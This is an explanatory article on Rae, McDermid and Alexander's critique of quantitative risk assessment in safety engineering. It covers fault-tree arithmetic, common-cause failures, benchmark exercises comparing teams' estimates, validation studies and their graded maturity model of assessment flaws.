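# The Science and Superstition of Quantitative Risk Assessment: Rae, McDermid and Alexander on when a risk number can be trusted

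## What quantitative risk assessment is and what the three authors argued

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) means estimating in numbers how likely a system is to cause harm and how much harm it would cause. Many engineers, especially in the nuclear industry, call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Companies, regulators and governments use the results to choose between designs, check whether a plant meets a legal limit, or decide whether a risk to the public is acceptable.

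Rae, McDermid and Alexander, three safety engineers then at the University of York, asked how anyone knows that quantitative risk assessment (QRA) works. *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (2012) compared what people rely on QRA to do with the evidence that it can do it, and found that good evidence was missing. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) extended the argument and added a graded list of flaws for judging a single assessment.

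### From pump failures to a top number

A quantitative risk assessment starts from hazards. Rae and colleagues define a hazard as a state of the system that can cause harm, especially death or injury, without anything else going wrong.

A chemical vessel, for example, may overheat dangerously unless it is cooled. Its main cooling fails about once in ten years, and it has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Under this definition, a hot vessel with no cooling is a hazard, but one broken pump is not, because the main cooling and the other pump would still have to fail before anyone got hurt.

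To put a number on that state, an engineer can draw a fault tree. This is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the component failures that could produce it branching out below. Engineers have used fault trees since the Minuteman missile and Boeing 747 projects of the 1960s. Where several failures must happen together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities; where any one of them would be enough, the engineer (roughly) adds them. Suppose each backup pump fails once in every 1,000 demands. Then:

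0.1 demands per year × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per year

That is one loss of cooling in 10 million years. This is the "top number", the assessment's single overall figure and usually the only part of it that people outside the project remember.

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one in every hundred pump failures has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flooded pump room or a mistake the same fitter made on both pumps. Each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands, but both fail together about once in 91,000 demands instead of once in a million. The top number becomes roughly one in 900,000 per year. This risk is eleven times higher, but an analyst could not see the increase by looking at either pump's failure record alone.

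Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the experience of Rae and colleagues, mishandled dependence between events is the most common flaw in probability calculations. Their most extreme case was a mechanical containment system with an estimated chance of failure of 1 in 10⁷² each time it was needed. A system needed once every second since the Big Bang would have been needed about 4 × 10¹⁷ times. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and twelve one-in-a-million chances multiplied together give 1 in 10⁷².

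Even a sound top number is shorthand. In Provan and Rae's podcast episode *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, Rae says that "risk is never a number", because an analyst is trying to describe a probability distribution over outcomes. Losing the cooling might spoil a batch on one occasion and cause an explosion on another. A QRA produces either separate probabilities for a set of described outcomes or, more ambitiously, the whole distribution.

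### The 2012 paper

Andrew (Drew) Rae is now an associate professor in the Safety Science Innovation Lab at Griffith University in Australia. CICA's *Dr Drew Rae*, a profile for a 2025 conference, describes his interest in the "myths, rituals and bad habits" around the work of managers and safety practitioners. John McDermid directs the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years, according to the university's *Our team*. Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at York, works mainly on automated testing and is also interested in robot safety and in whether safety engineering methods do what they should.

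That last interest came before the QRA work. In 2010, Alexander, Rae and Mark Nicholson wrote a paper on how researchers in system safety evaluate their own techniques, and came away with the impression that hardly anyone had studied whether those techniques were fit for purpose. QRA was a natural technique to examine next because it was old, widely used and sometimes compulsory. Rae, McDermid and Alexander presented the new paper in Helsinki in June 2012, at a joint meeting of the main international conference on probabilistic safety assessment and the annual European safety and reliability conference, where much of the audience presumably did QRA for a living.

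The paper opens by observing that regulators often ask the public to accept estimates of "risk", which people cannot directly perceive. Rae and colleagues argue that faith in these estimates is supported by logical reasoning but not by empirical evidence, and that the evidence that does exist shows human reasoning about risk to be highly unreliable. In the pump calculation, the figure of one in 10 million follows if the failure rates are right, the pumps are independent, and the engineer has thought of every way to lose cooling. The logic is valid, but it gives no reason to believe any of those three assumptions.

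What counts as evidence depends on what QRA is supposed to achieve, and the authors found no academic or industrial source that spelled this out. So they inferred the properties QRA must have from how engineers and regulators use its results. In an example from the 2014 paper, someone writes in a report that a public focus group saw the assessment and found the risks acceptable. The writer is relying on the group having understood the assessment well enough to judge, whether or not the report mentions it.

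The same reasoning works for the pumps. A regulator who licenses the vessel because one in 10 million is below the legal limit needs the number to be accurate, at least to within the distance between the estimate and the limit. An engineer who draws the tree, notices that both pumps share a power supply and fits a second one needs much less. The number could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the second supply would still be a good idea. (The 2014 paper sorts these different demands into three claims, from strong to weak.)

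Rae, McDermid and Alexander then asked what evidence could realistically exist for each required property. They considered whether anyone could test the property directly and, if not, whether anyone could at least test the arguments for and against it. This step addresses the obvious excuse that nobody can demand evidence about accidents too rare to observe, because indirect tests are possible. For instance, several teams can assess the same plant separately, and if their answers are far apart, most of them must be wrong, whatever the true risk is.

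They then looked for the evidence. Rae and colleagues concluded that it is possible to test whether QRA has the properties people expect of it, but that good evidence was not available. They argued that this lack of evidence casts doubt on how much QRA contributes to safety, but not necessarily on the safety of the industries that use it. A chemical plant can be safe because of cautious design and good maintenance, however good or bad its risk assessment is.

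The abstract ends with the finding that no evidence shows that any benefits of QRA come from the numbers. They might come from the systematic analysis that an engineer has to do before calculating anything. To draw the pump tree, for example, someone must ask what each pump needs in order to start, who maintains it and what the two pumps have in common.

Nobody has shown that the numbers add nothing, either. Having to fill in a probability may push an analyst to investigate a branch they would otherwise have passed over, and the 2014 paper acknowledges that such improvements may be the most important result of trying to quantify safety. Settling the matter would require comparing teams that did the full calculation with similar teams that stopped at the diagram.

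### Why accident-free years settle so little

Risk analysts usually don't find out whether their predictions were right, unlike most people who make predictions for a living. A weather forecaster, for example, can check a few hundred forecasts a year. Rae and colleagues explain the difference in their 2014 paper. If a quantitative risk assessment (QRA) predicts one accident in a million years, a plant that runs for its whole forty-year life without an accident provides "negligible evidence" that the QRA was correct.

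If the chance of an accident in any one year is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of one in a million, the chance of forty years without an accident is 0.99996. If the analysts were badly wrong and the true rate is one in a thousand, the chance is still about 0.96. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after forty years without an accident, raise their probability for the lower rate only from 50% to 51%.

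Combining the records of many plants helps to a limited extent. The table gives the probability of seeing no accident, first for one plant and then for a hundred identical plants that each run for forty years.

| True accident rate per plant per year | One plant, 40 years | 100 plants, 40 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |
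| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99996 | 0.996 |

A clean record across the hundred plants would be good reason to reject a rate of one in a thousand. It would barely help distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, and that tenfold difference can easily decide whether a plant meets its target. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million accident-free plant-years. Real plants also differ from one another, and engineers change them over the decades, so pooling their records makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

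An accident, on the other hand, is strong evidence about the true rate. At least one accident in forty years is nearly a thousand times more likely if the yearly rate is one in a thousand than if it is one in a million. But QRA matters most for events that nobody is willing to see happen even once, such as a nuclear meltdown, so everyone involved works hard to prevent the accidents that would provide this evidence.

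Engineers can test single components, and a few thousand test starts would show whether a pump really fails about once in a thousand. It is much harder to test how often components fail together. Suppose the staff test both backup pumps together every month for forty years, which makes 480 trials. Even if the shared cause from the earlier example is real, and the true risk is eleven times the estimate, the chance of seeing even one joint failure in those trials is about half a percent.

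This means a wrong risk estimate can go unnoticed for a very long time, although it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. In most fields, that would be a reason to do more deliberate testing. Rae and colleagues found little such testing, and they describe the combination as leaving the profession "in almost total darkness" about whether QRA works.

### From the conference paper to the journal

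Practitioners were soon discussing the conference paper. On 7 May 2013 Andy Loebl, writing from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sent the System Safety mailing list a magazine article about how safe is safe enough. Loebl had little faith in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which seemed to him to restate qualitative judgement in numbers so that it could pass for mathematics. He wanted to know how much confidence the York people had in the results.

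Alexander (2013) replied in *How safe is safe?* the next morning and pointed Loebl to the Helsinki paper. His summary was that there were "a lot of big claims" about the value of PRA and "precious little evidence to support them". He had left himself off the list of authors, so he wrote again fourteen minutes later to say that he was one of them and was happy to discuss the paper. By the end of the month, Loebl (2013) had read it along with several other recommended works, and thanked the list for its help in the same thread.

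Alexander's summary resembles Loebl's complaint but claims less. Loebl suspected that the numbers are disguised judgement. Alexander and his co-authors held that nobody had shown what the numbers are worth, which leaves open that they are worth something. Loebl also thought PRA had caught on partly because it was simple and cheap, whereas the 2014 paper calls QRA techniques elaborate, time-consuming and expensive. If the paper is right, the missing evidence matters more, because the money could go to other safety work.

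The 2014 paper, published in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, acknowledges the Helsinki paper as its earlier version. It deals only with safety, while the 2012 abstract also mentions environmental and financial regulation. The abstract reports only that good evidence is missing, but the journal paper concludes that the evidence contradicts the strongest claim, that the top-level numbers are accurate enough to base decisions on. About half of the journal paper has a new purpose, which is to present a "maturity model" that grades an assessment by the worst kind of flaw in it.

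Rae and colleagues think that QRA, done well, probably helps people to design safer systems, and they regard some estimate of the absolute size of a risk as a necessary part of good regulation. Any such estimate is QRA by definition, so they could not advise giving QRA up. They also do not recommend replacing numbers with words. An analyst who calls a risk "low" can forget the flooded pump room just as easily as one who calls it one in 10 million, and Rae and colleagues expect many of the same flaws to be about as common in qualitative work.

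Rae, McDermid and Alexander advise being sceptical of any particular assessment, using QRA mainly to find ways to manage risk, and avoiding decisions that depend heavily on the number being right. They acknowledge that their own good opinion of the method also lacks evidence, and one section is headed "We Believe that QRA is Valuable, but We Cannot Show It".

Defenders of QRA usually answer its critics by separating good assessments from bad ones and blaming the failures on the bad ones. Rae and colleagues accept the distinction, and accept that problems with the practice in general do not prove that a given report is flawed. But the distinction is only useful to someone who can tell whether a particular report is good or bad, and they call that sort of review "itself a black art".

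## Deciding what a risk number is claimed to do, and whether evidence supports it

How accurate a risk number has to be depends on what its readers will use it for, so anyone judging an assessment should first find out its intended use. Rae and colleagues identified eight uses from the purposes stated in a collection of real assessment reports, and matched these uses to three claims about QRA.

### Three claims, from strongest to weakest

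| Claim | Uses that depend on it | Verdict of Rae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world accuracy: the top number is accurate enough to lead to correct decisions | Comparing a risk with a target; accepting or refusing a risk as public policy; classifying a substance or technology; responding to public concern; choosing between designs | False |
| Cost-effective usefulness: QRA makes systems measurably safer than similar work without numbers does | Finding improvements to a design; choosing between designs; weighing risk against other concerns; tracking risk over time | Unsupported |
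| Usefulness: QRA brings some benefit, though perhaps no more than its rivals | None in particular (this is the fall-back position) | Plausible, but too weak to justify the expense |

Choosing between designs appears twice in the table because engineers can either pick the design with the lower top number or use the two models to see where each design is weak.

QRA is seldom the only basis for a decision. Engineers may also review the design against standards or look separately for common causes of failure. Rae and colleagues accept that this work can make up for weaknesses in a QRA, but only if the weaknesses are visible enough for someone to know what to check.

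While looking for evidence on the three claims, Rae and colleagues found a critic's statement that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They traced it to an earlier work, where it was a hypothetical remark with no data behind it.

### How much error a decision can bear

Suppose an aircraft system must fail dangerously less than once in a million flight hours, and analysts estimate 8 failures in 10 million hours. The system appears to meet the target, with this much room to spare:

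10 in 10 million − 8 in 10 million = 2 in 10 million

If the true rate is more than 25% above the estimate, the system breaks the limit even though the report shows it passing. That is a very small margin of error for a rare event.

The vessel with two backup pumps has a larger margin for error. Its estimated risk was one loss of cooling in 10 million years, so if the limit is one in a million years, the true risk can be ten times the estimate before the decision is wrong. The shared causes of pump failure, which made the risk eleven times higher, would push it just over that limit, but they would not change the decision if the limit were one in 100,000 years.

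Before reading the rest of the report, a reader can divide the limit by the estimate to get the factor by which the estimate can be too low before the true risk exceeds the limit. The reader then needs to find out whether QRA is usually that accurate.

### Several teams, one plant

The ideal test of risk estimates would be to build many copies of the same system, run them for thirty years and count the accidents. Nobody can do that, and Rae and colleagues found direct comparisons of estimates with outcomes only for fairly frequent events, such as failures of sub-systems in reactors and the space shuttle. They therefore relied on a weaker test, reliability, which is how closely results agree when different people apply the method to the same system.

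If one team's estimate is 10,000 times another's, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 100 or more, so low reliability rules out accuracy. Agreement between teams proves much less, because they may all have taken the same wrong failure rate from the same handbook.

The most detailed evidence comes from ASSURANCE, a European benchmark exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams included consultants, research institutes and the British safety regulator. All had the same documents and the same answers to their questions about the plant, but each used its own methods. Six estimated how often eleven specified accidents would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent barriers would have to fail.

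Some of the disagreement in the first round was about basic facts. The teams' assumed lengths for one pipe ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. The organisers then asked everyone to recalculate with the same pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
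| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch feeding pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |

The first round probably exaggerates the problem, since an analyst working for a real plant can ask the staff how long a pipe is. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their figures don't entirely fit that description. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than six hundredfold.

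The estimates for the unloading arm show why it is hard to know which team to believe. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for the first cause and guessed the rest, and the guesses raised its estimate to 350 times the next highest. Without that team, the estimates would differ by a factor of only 40, but partly because no remaining team had quantified the risk of a truck moving while still connected. The exercise could not show whether the first team's estimate was the worst of the six or the best.

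Teams could also agree on a figure without their agreement being good evidence for it. For the feeding pipe, three teams gave the same recalculated figure of 9 leaks in 10 million years because they had all multiplied a generic rate, about one failure in 10 million years per metre of pipe, by the same 10 metres and the same hours of use. If that rate is wrong for this pipe, all three figures are wrong.

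The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. When they modelled a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held it, and one that 40% of the roof failed. More recently, Attia and Sinha, in *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, applied a widely used risk model to an offshore gas platform. Two rules for deciding whether gas escapes all at once or continuously gave toxic consequences that differed more than 31-fold.

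Whether such differences change a decision depends on how far the estimates are from the limit. The ASSURANCE organisers invented a dense population around the store, and the teams estimated how many people a single accident would affect at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Their answers differed by a factor of 100, from 20 to 2,000 people. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so every team that did the calculation put the plant over the limit.

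A planner deciding where to allow houses would have had more trouble. Under the Dutch rules for new plants, the boundary for housing lay where a permanent resident's risk of death was one in a million per year. In one team's results, that boundary was on average 820 metres from the plant, and in another's it was 1,676 metres. A house between those distances could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on which team the planner had hired.

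### Checking the figure of six orders of magnitude

Rae and colleagues cite ASSURANCE and two other benchmark exercises. They write that teams' estimates of the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by six.

The earliest exercise, which Amendola and colleagues reported in 1992, ran from 1988 to 1990 with eleven teams. The plant was an ammonia store, according to a project record in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that the final results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, which was one reason for the later project.

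The third exercise, which Rae and colleagues cite from a 2009 article by Fabbri and Contini, appears to be BEQUAR. Unlike the earlier exercises, it gave reviewers from nine countries one existing analysis, of a food-processing plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*). The reviewers acted as government inspectors and could drop accident scenarios, add new ones or change the frequencies. Their opinions varied at least as much as the results of the earlier exercises. Because the reviewers did not produce the analysis themselves, this is only indirect evidence about producing an assessment.

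In ASSURANCE, the widest spread in accident frequencies is a little over four orders of magnitude. The spread exceeded three orders for four of the eleven accidents in the first round, and for two under shared assumptions. The figure of six orders may refer to estimates of deaths, which combine errors in frequency and consequences, but the ASSURANCE frequencies do not support it. A spread of four orders is still far too wide for most decisions. The verdict that risk numbers are not accurate about the real world therefore holds as a general rule, although a particular number may be accurate enough if it is very far from the limit.

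### Predictions compared with accidents

Some accidents are common enough to count, so predictions about them can be checked. Developers of British offshore wind farms must assess the danger to shipping before they build. In *Assessing the Validity of Navigation Risk Assessments*, Rawson and Brito carried out a reality check on these assessments, comparing their predictions with the later accident record. They identified 54 projects, found assessments for 26, and could extract usable lists of scored hazards from 18.

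They then searched accident databases and other records for 2010 to 2019. Across 38 wind farms, with about 272 combined years of construction and operation, they found 29 cases of a vessel striking a fixed structure, or 2.9 a year. The median assessment implied 7 to 67 a year. The predicted rate per wind farm was 1.7 to 16.7 times the actual rate.

That range is wide mainly because the assessments scored likelihood in bands. A typical band ran from once a year to once in ten years, so Rawson and Brito calculated results for the top, middle and bottom of each band. Even the bottom values overestimated strikes overall by a factor of 1.7, but the databases probably miss some minor accidents, which could account for much of that gap. Missing accidents are less likely to explain the whole gap for the middle values, which were about 3.5 times too high. A score that covers a factor of ten also cannot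 show that a risk is 20% below a limit.

The assessors' predictions were most accurate for the accidents they had seen most often. For the wind farms' own service vessels, which accounted for nearly all the recorded strikes, the predictions ranged from about right to ten times too high. For collisions between vessels, they were 3 to 34 times too high. No commercial ship hit a turbine, although the assessments implied between 0.3 and 27 such accidents over the period.

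Because Rawson and Brito compared typical predictions with a national average, and some of the assessed wind farms had never been built, their study is evidence about the general practice but cannot show which individual assessments were wrong. It does show that risk assessments can be too pessimistic, whereas the errors for the pumps were optimistic. Pessimistic errors can lead planners to demand expensive precautions or refuse a wind farm that would have been safe enough.

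### Whether QRA is useful when the top number is wrong

Defenders of QRA have often been willing to give up the estimate of total risk. Rae and colleagues describe a 2004 defence in which the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis answered sceptics in the popular press but chose not to defend that estimate. He argued that engineers need numbers to rank accident scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines, communicate with everyone involved and show what they are uncertain about.

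ASSURANCE gives some support to the point about ranking. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The team that counted barriers put it among the most likely, because there were few barriers to prevent it. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. So estimating frequencies changed the ranking, and the teams that did so largely agreed with each other. But their agreement does not prove the ranking right. It was also fragile, because when one team raised its estimate for the truck's tank in the second round, the accident moved to fourth most likely of the eleven in that team's ranking.

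Disagreement matters less for this kind of use. Rae and colleagues point out that several very different models of one plant could each reveal something about its safety, so hiring several teams might be good value. The participants in BEQUAR likewise thought the detailed study of the plant could matter more than the final figure. But nobody has yet compared teams that use numbers with teams that don't, and researchers would need a way to measure usefulness to do so. Rae and colleagues approve of Alexander and Kelly's proposal to count the distinct chains of causes that each method uncovers.

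Rae and colleagues report that the risk researchers Terje Aven and Bjørnar Heide distinguish two ways a risk number can be valid. It may be close to the true risk, or it may properly express how uncertain the assessor is. In the second sense, two teams with different knowledge can give very different figures and both be valid. This is a reasonable account of probability, but it doesn't justify comparing the number with a legal limit. A regulator who wants to know whether a plant is safe enough would learn only how confident one team of analysts is. Aven and Heide think estimates are unlikely to be close to the true risk in practice.

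In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed the theories of validity, the methods for checking an assessment and the evidence for the claims people make about QRA. They too found much less research on whether QRA is valid than its wide use in industry calls for.

### Miller's case for giving up risk prediction

Keith Miller, an independent safety consultant, worked with QRA for ten years and then stopped using it. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018), he argues that QRA has no useful technical applications and that industry should replace it with "well-reasoned arguments".

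One of his objections is that most recorded leaks in the process industries are small ones from worn seals or badly tightened bolts, whereas major accidents usually start with something else, such as brittle metal or too much pressure. Averages hide these causes. For example, if only 1% of installations can suffer brittle fracture, and analysts average the recorded cases over all installations, they understate the risk at the vulnerable ones a hundredfold.

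Miller also rejects the common view that errors cancel when analysts only compare options. Suppose two options have risks of 5 and 4, and each figure may be wrong by 1 in either direction. The true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 3, so the option that looks safer may be more dangerous. If both figures are ten times too high for the same reason, the difference between them is also ten times too high, which would invalidate a calculation of whether a safety measure is worth its cost. But the options would still be ranked correctly, so this part of the argument is not a reason to avoid using QRA to choose between similar designs whose errors are mostly shared.

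British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but Miller found nothing in the main safety legislation that requires them to calculate those risks. Rules for offshore installations did require this until 2005. If a control room must survive an explosion, he would have engineers identify the worst leak they can reasonably foresee, calculate the pressure the resulting explosion would put on the wall, and build the wall to withstand it. Everyone could then see and challenge the reasoning.

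This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but someone still has to judge likelihood, for example by deciding that a 25-millimetre hole is reasonably foreseeable and a larger one is not. Miller reports that his approach has worked in every safety case where he used it and has saved money, and that regulators have accepted safety cases without any risk numbers. This is one practitioner's experience without a comparison group, and QRA's supporters have the same kind of evidence for its usefulness.

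## Reviewing a risk assessment for flaws, level by level

The poor agreement between teams is evidence against risk numbers in general, but an analyst can reply that their own assessment doesn't have the usual problems. Rae and colleagues think this can be a good reply if there is a full list of problems to check the assessment against. Their maturity model is meant to be that list, with 78 flaws sorted into four levels by how badly each could undermine an assessment.

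An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed at the levels below. For example, if a report never explains where the system's boundary lies, the assessment stays at Level One, however good its calculations are. A reviewer can therefore start at the lowest level and, after finding a flaw there, leave the subtler problems for later.

| Level | Flaws listed | Condition of the assessment | What a reader can still use it for |
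|---|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | 12 | The record is too incomplete to show whether the analysts did the work properly | Nothing, unless the reader can find the missing facts elsewhere |
| Two: invalid | 36 | Errors greatly outweigh the real uncertainty about the risk | Perhaps one specific decision, if a skilled reader allows for the flaws |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | 22 | Errors are probably about as large as the real uncertainty | More decisions, because a skilled reader can often work out how large the error could be |
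| Four: accurate but challengeable | 8 | Competent people disagree, and existing knowledge cannot settle the matter | Nearly everything that an accurate number would allow, within limits that the report makes clear |
| Omega: ideal | None | No criticism or new science could overturn it | Any decision, but no real assessment can reach this level |

### Level One: an incomplete record

At Level One, the reviewer tries to reconstruct the assessment from the report. The listed flaws include system descriptions without version numbers, an undefined system boundary and a method too vague to repeat. Suppose a report on the chemical vessel gives the risk as one loss of cooling in 10 million years, but doesn't mention whether the electricity supply is part of the system. Even a skilled reader cannot tell whether the figure includes power cuts.

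Version numbers matter because designs change while analysts are working. Rae and colleagues have pointed out errors in an assessment only to learn that the problem was "already fixed in the design". The analysts had assessed an out-of-date system, which left little reason to trust the rest of their work. Other analysts leave their conclusions out of the report and present them separately in a slide show. Charles Haddon-Cave criticised this practice in his review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan.

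Poor paperwork counts as worse than a wrong calculation because a competent engineer can allow for a mistake that is visible in the report, but not for one that nobody can find.

### Level Two: missing causes and missing conditions

Next, the reviewer compares the report with the real system and looks for contradictions within the report. The most important flaws at this level are probably omissions. In the experience of Rae and colleagues, assessments often leave out a whole category of causes, such as software, human error or maintenance. The risk number may then be right for the causes the analysts considered, but readers take it to be the risk from all causes.

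There is some direct evidence that analysts omit hazards. Suokas and Pyy compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years, and found significant gaps in the analyses. The analysts were best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying management and design problems. Carter and Smith found similar gaps in construction projects when they compared the hazards analysts had listed with those the analysts could reasonably have foreseen from industry-wide experience.

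Crawford looked at the few cases where a safety estimate could be compared with later accidents, and found that the accidents had come from causes nobody had quantified. This is partly to be expected even with good analysis, because engineers tend to fix the dangers they have studied, so the remaining accidents come from other causes. But the calculated number still left out the causes that mattered most.

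The Fukushima nuclear plant was designed to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling had suggested that a 15.7-metre tsunami was credible, and a wave of about 14 metres caused the accident. A risk calculation that assumed waves within the design limit could have been correct about every pump and valve and still have left out the wave that caused the accident.

An omission is not a flaw if the report discloses it. Apostolakis, in his defence of QRA, approved of leaving software out of some assessments because he thought there was no valid way to model its failures. In that case, the report should describe its top number as the risk from hardware failures, and someone should examine the software in another way.

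Contradictions are easier to find, because the reviewer needs only the report. In one report that Rae and colleagues reviewed, a hazard was considered acceptable because of a safety measure described in a later section. According to that section, the engineers had abandoned the measure because of technical problems and had not proposed a replacement. In another report, the conclusion was that safety measures made all the risks tolerable, but the report discussed measures for only some of the hazards.

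Failing to report limitations is also a Level Two flaw, and even a careful analyst may not be able to prevent its effects. An analyst might tell a meeting that the risk of an accident is 1 in 100 million per year if the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct. The analyst means that someone has to monitor the failure rates and test the model, but the audience may remember only the number. A reviewer should check that the summary states the condition next to the number, since many readers will read no further.

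Results that only just meet a target also deserve suspicion. In the 1970s, a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed an American study of reactor safety and wrote of "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". In other words, analysts with some freedom to choose their inputs may choose the ones that satisfy the regulator. An estimate of 8 failures in 10 million hours against a limit of 10 may be honest, but the reviewer should ask which inputs the analysts changed before arriving at it.

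### Levels Three and Four: errors with a limit, and honest disagreement

A Level Three assessment covers the right things but handles some of them badly. For example, the analysts may have used historical data without asking whether it applied to this system. They may have noted uncertainties in the inputs without working out how much each one affected the final result, an analysis that Rae and colleagues rarely see. They may also have made no plan to keep the assessment up to date.

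A skilled reader can often estimate how much harm such a flaw could do. Suppose that the failure rate for the vessel's two backup pumps comes from an industry handbook, and that the true rate at this plant could be up to three times higher. The rate enters the calculation twice, once for each pump, so the top number could be nine times too low:

0.1 demands per year × 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.0000009 per year

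That is about one loss of cooling in 1.1 million years. If the legal limit is one in a million years, the vessel still passes, and the reader can use the assessment for this decision without better data. If the limit is one in 5 million years, someone needs to test the pumps.

At Level Four, the analysts have used the available evidence properly and the remaining disputes are scientific. Experts may disagree about whether to include a certain study, or whether results at high doses also apply at low ones. Rae and colleagues count these disputes as flaws in the model but consider them far less serious than ignoring evidence, and finding such a gap in knowledge may even be a benefit of the assessment. They had to look outside system safety for examples, which they took from official reviews of a pesticide and of gluten in food.

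### Twelve bolts and the limits of the levels

The containment system with twelve bolts and an estimated failure chance of 1 in 10⁷² is a good test of the levels. Rae and colleagues don't report the failure chance the analysts gave each bolt, so one in a million per bolt is a reconstruction that fits the total.

Now suppose that 1% of bolt failures have a cause that breaks all twelve bolts at once, such as a bad batch of steel or a fitter who used the wrong torque. The chance of losing all of them is then at least:

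1% × 1 in 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000,000

This is 10⁶⁴ times the original estimate. The exact percentage hardly matters, because even if only one bolt failure in a million had a shared cause, the chance would be 1 in 10¹², still 10⁶⁰ times the estimate. Adding bolts would make the calculated number smaller but would not remove the shared cause.

The 1% is only an illustration, but shared causes are common in real accidents. Beer reviewed 609 reports of aircraft accidents and incidents and could confirm a common-cause failure in 11% of them. The 11% is a share of accidents and incidents, not of component failures, so it cannot replace the 1% in the calculation. Accident reports rarely refer to the original risk assessment, so Beer's figure also doesn't show how often analysts had missed the shared cause.

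In the maturity model, wrongly assuming independence is a Level Three flaw, and flaws at that level are supposed to distort a result without dominating it. For the bolts, the flaw made the result meaningless. The model still gives the right verdict, because one of the Level Two flaws is a result that is obviously unrealistic, and 1 in 10⁷² certainly qualifies. (So does the most extreme figure that Crawford came across, 1 in 10⁴⁴.)

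But this only works when the result is absurd. The same mistake made the risk for the vessel with two pumps look eleven times lower than it was, and the resulting estimate of one in 10 million years looks ordinary. An assessment whose worst flaw was this mistake would stay at Level Three, even though the true risk could easily be over the plant's limit. So the level is only a rough guide to how much a flaw matters. A reviewer who finds an assumption of independence should redo the calculation with a plausible share of common causes and see whether the decision changes.

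### Testing the model against nine peer reviews

Rae and colleagues wanted the model to be complete, realistic and correctly ordered, so they checked it against academic literature on errors in risk assessment, their own experience, and nine published peer reviews. Four of the reviews were about engineered systems: a laboratory for dangerous animal diseases, a landfill, nuclear reactors and the space shuttle. The others were about subjects such as melamine in food and radon in drinking water. Rae matched the reviewers' criticisms to the list of flaws, and Alexander independently did the same for some of the reviews.

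The reviewers had reported 76 of the 78 flaws between them. The other two were applying the criteria for acceptable risk incorrectly and answering the wrong question, and Rae, McDermid and Alexander had seen both in their own work. This is decent evidence that the flaws are real, although 20 of them appeared in only one review.

It is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. Whenever the authors found an error that the list didn't cover, they extended the list, so it was bound to fit these sources. A proper test would use new reviews and count the errors that the list doesn't cover. Matching a reviewer's comment to a flaw is also subjective, as the authors acknowledge, and they don't report how often Rae and Alexander agreed. They also warn that peer reviewers may rarely or never detect some kinds of flaw.

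Common-cause failures may be an example. The authors often see mishandled dependence, but only one of the nine reviews, the Lewis committee's review of the reactor study, reported it. The most common flaws, reported in six reviews each, were ignoring the possibility that the methods or models are unreliable and failing to recommend needed checks on the conclusions.

Rae and colleagues recorded which review found which flaw, so readers can grade the nine assessments, although the paper does not. Seven had at least one Level One flaw, including those for the reactors and the space shuttle. The other two had Level Two flaws. If the rule is applied strictly, none of the nine gets past Level Two, and nobody could safely use the seven with Level One flaws for anything.

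The assessments may really have been that bad, but the rule ignores how serious each instance of a flaw is, so one missing reference counts as much as a missing method. With a long report and a determined reviewer, almost any assessment might end up at Level One. A scale that puts nearly everything in the bottom two levels is useful for showing what to fix first, but not for telling a fairly good assessment from a bad one.

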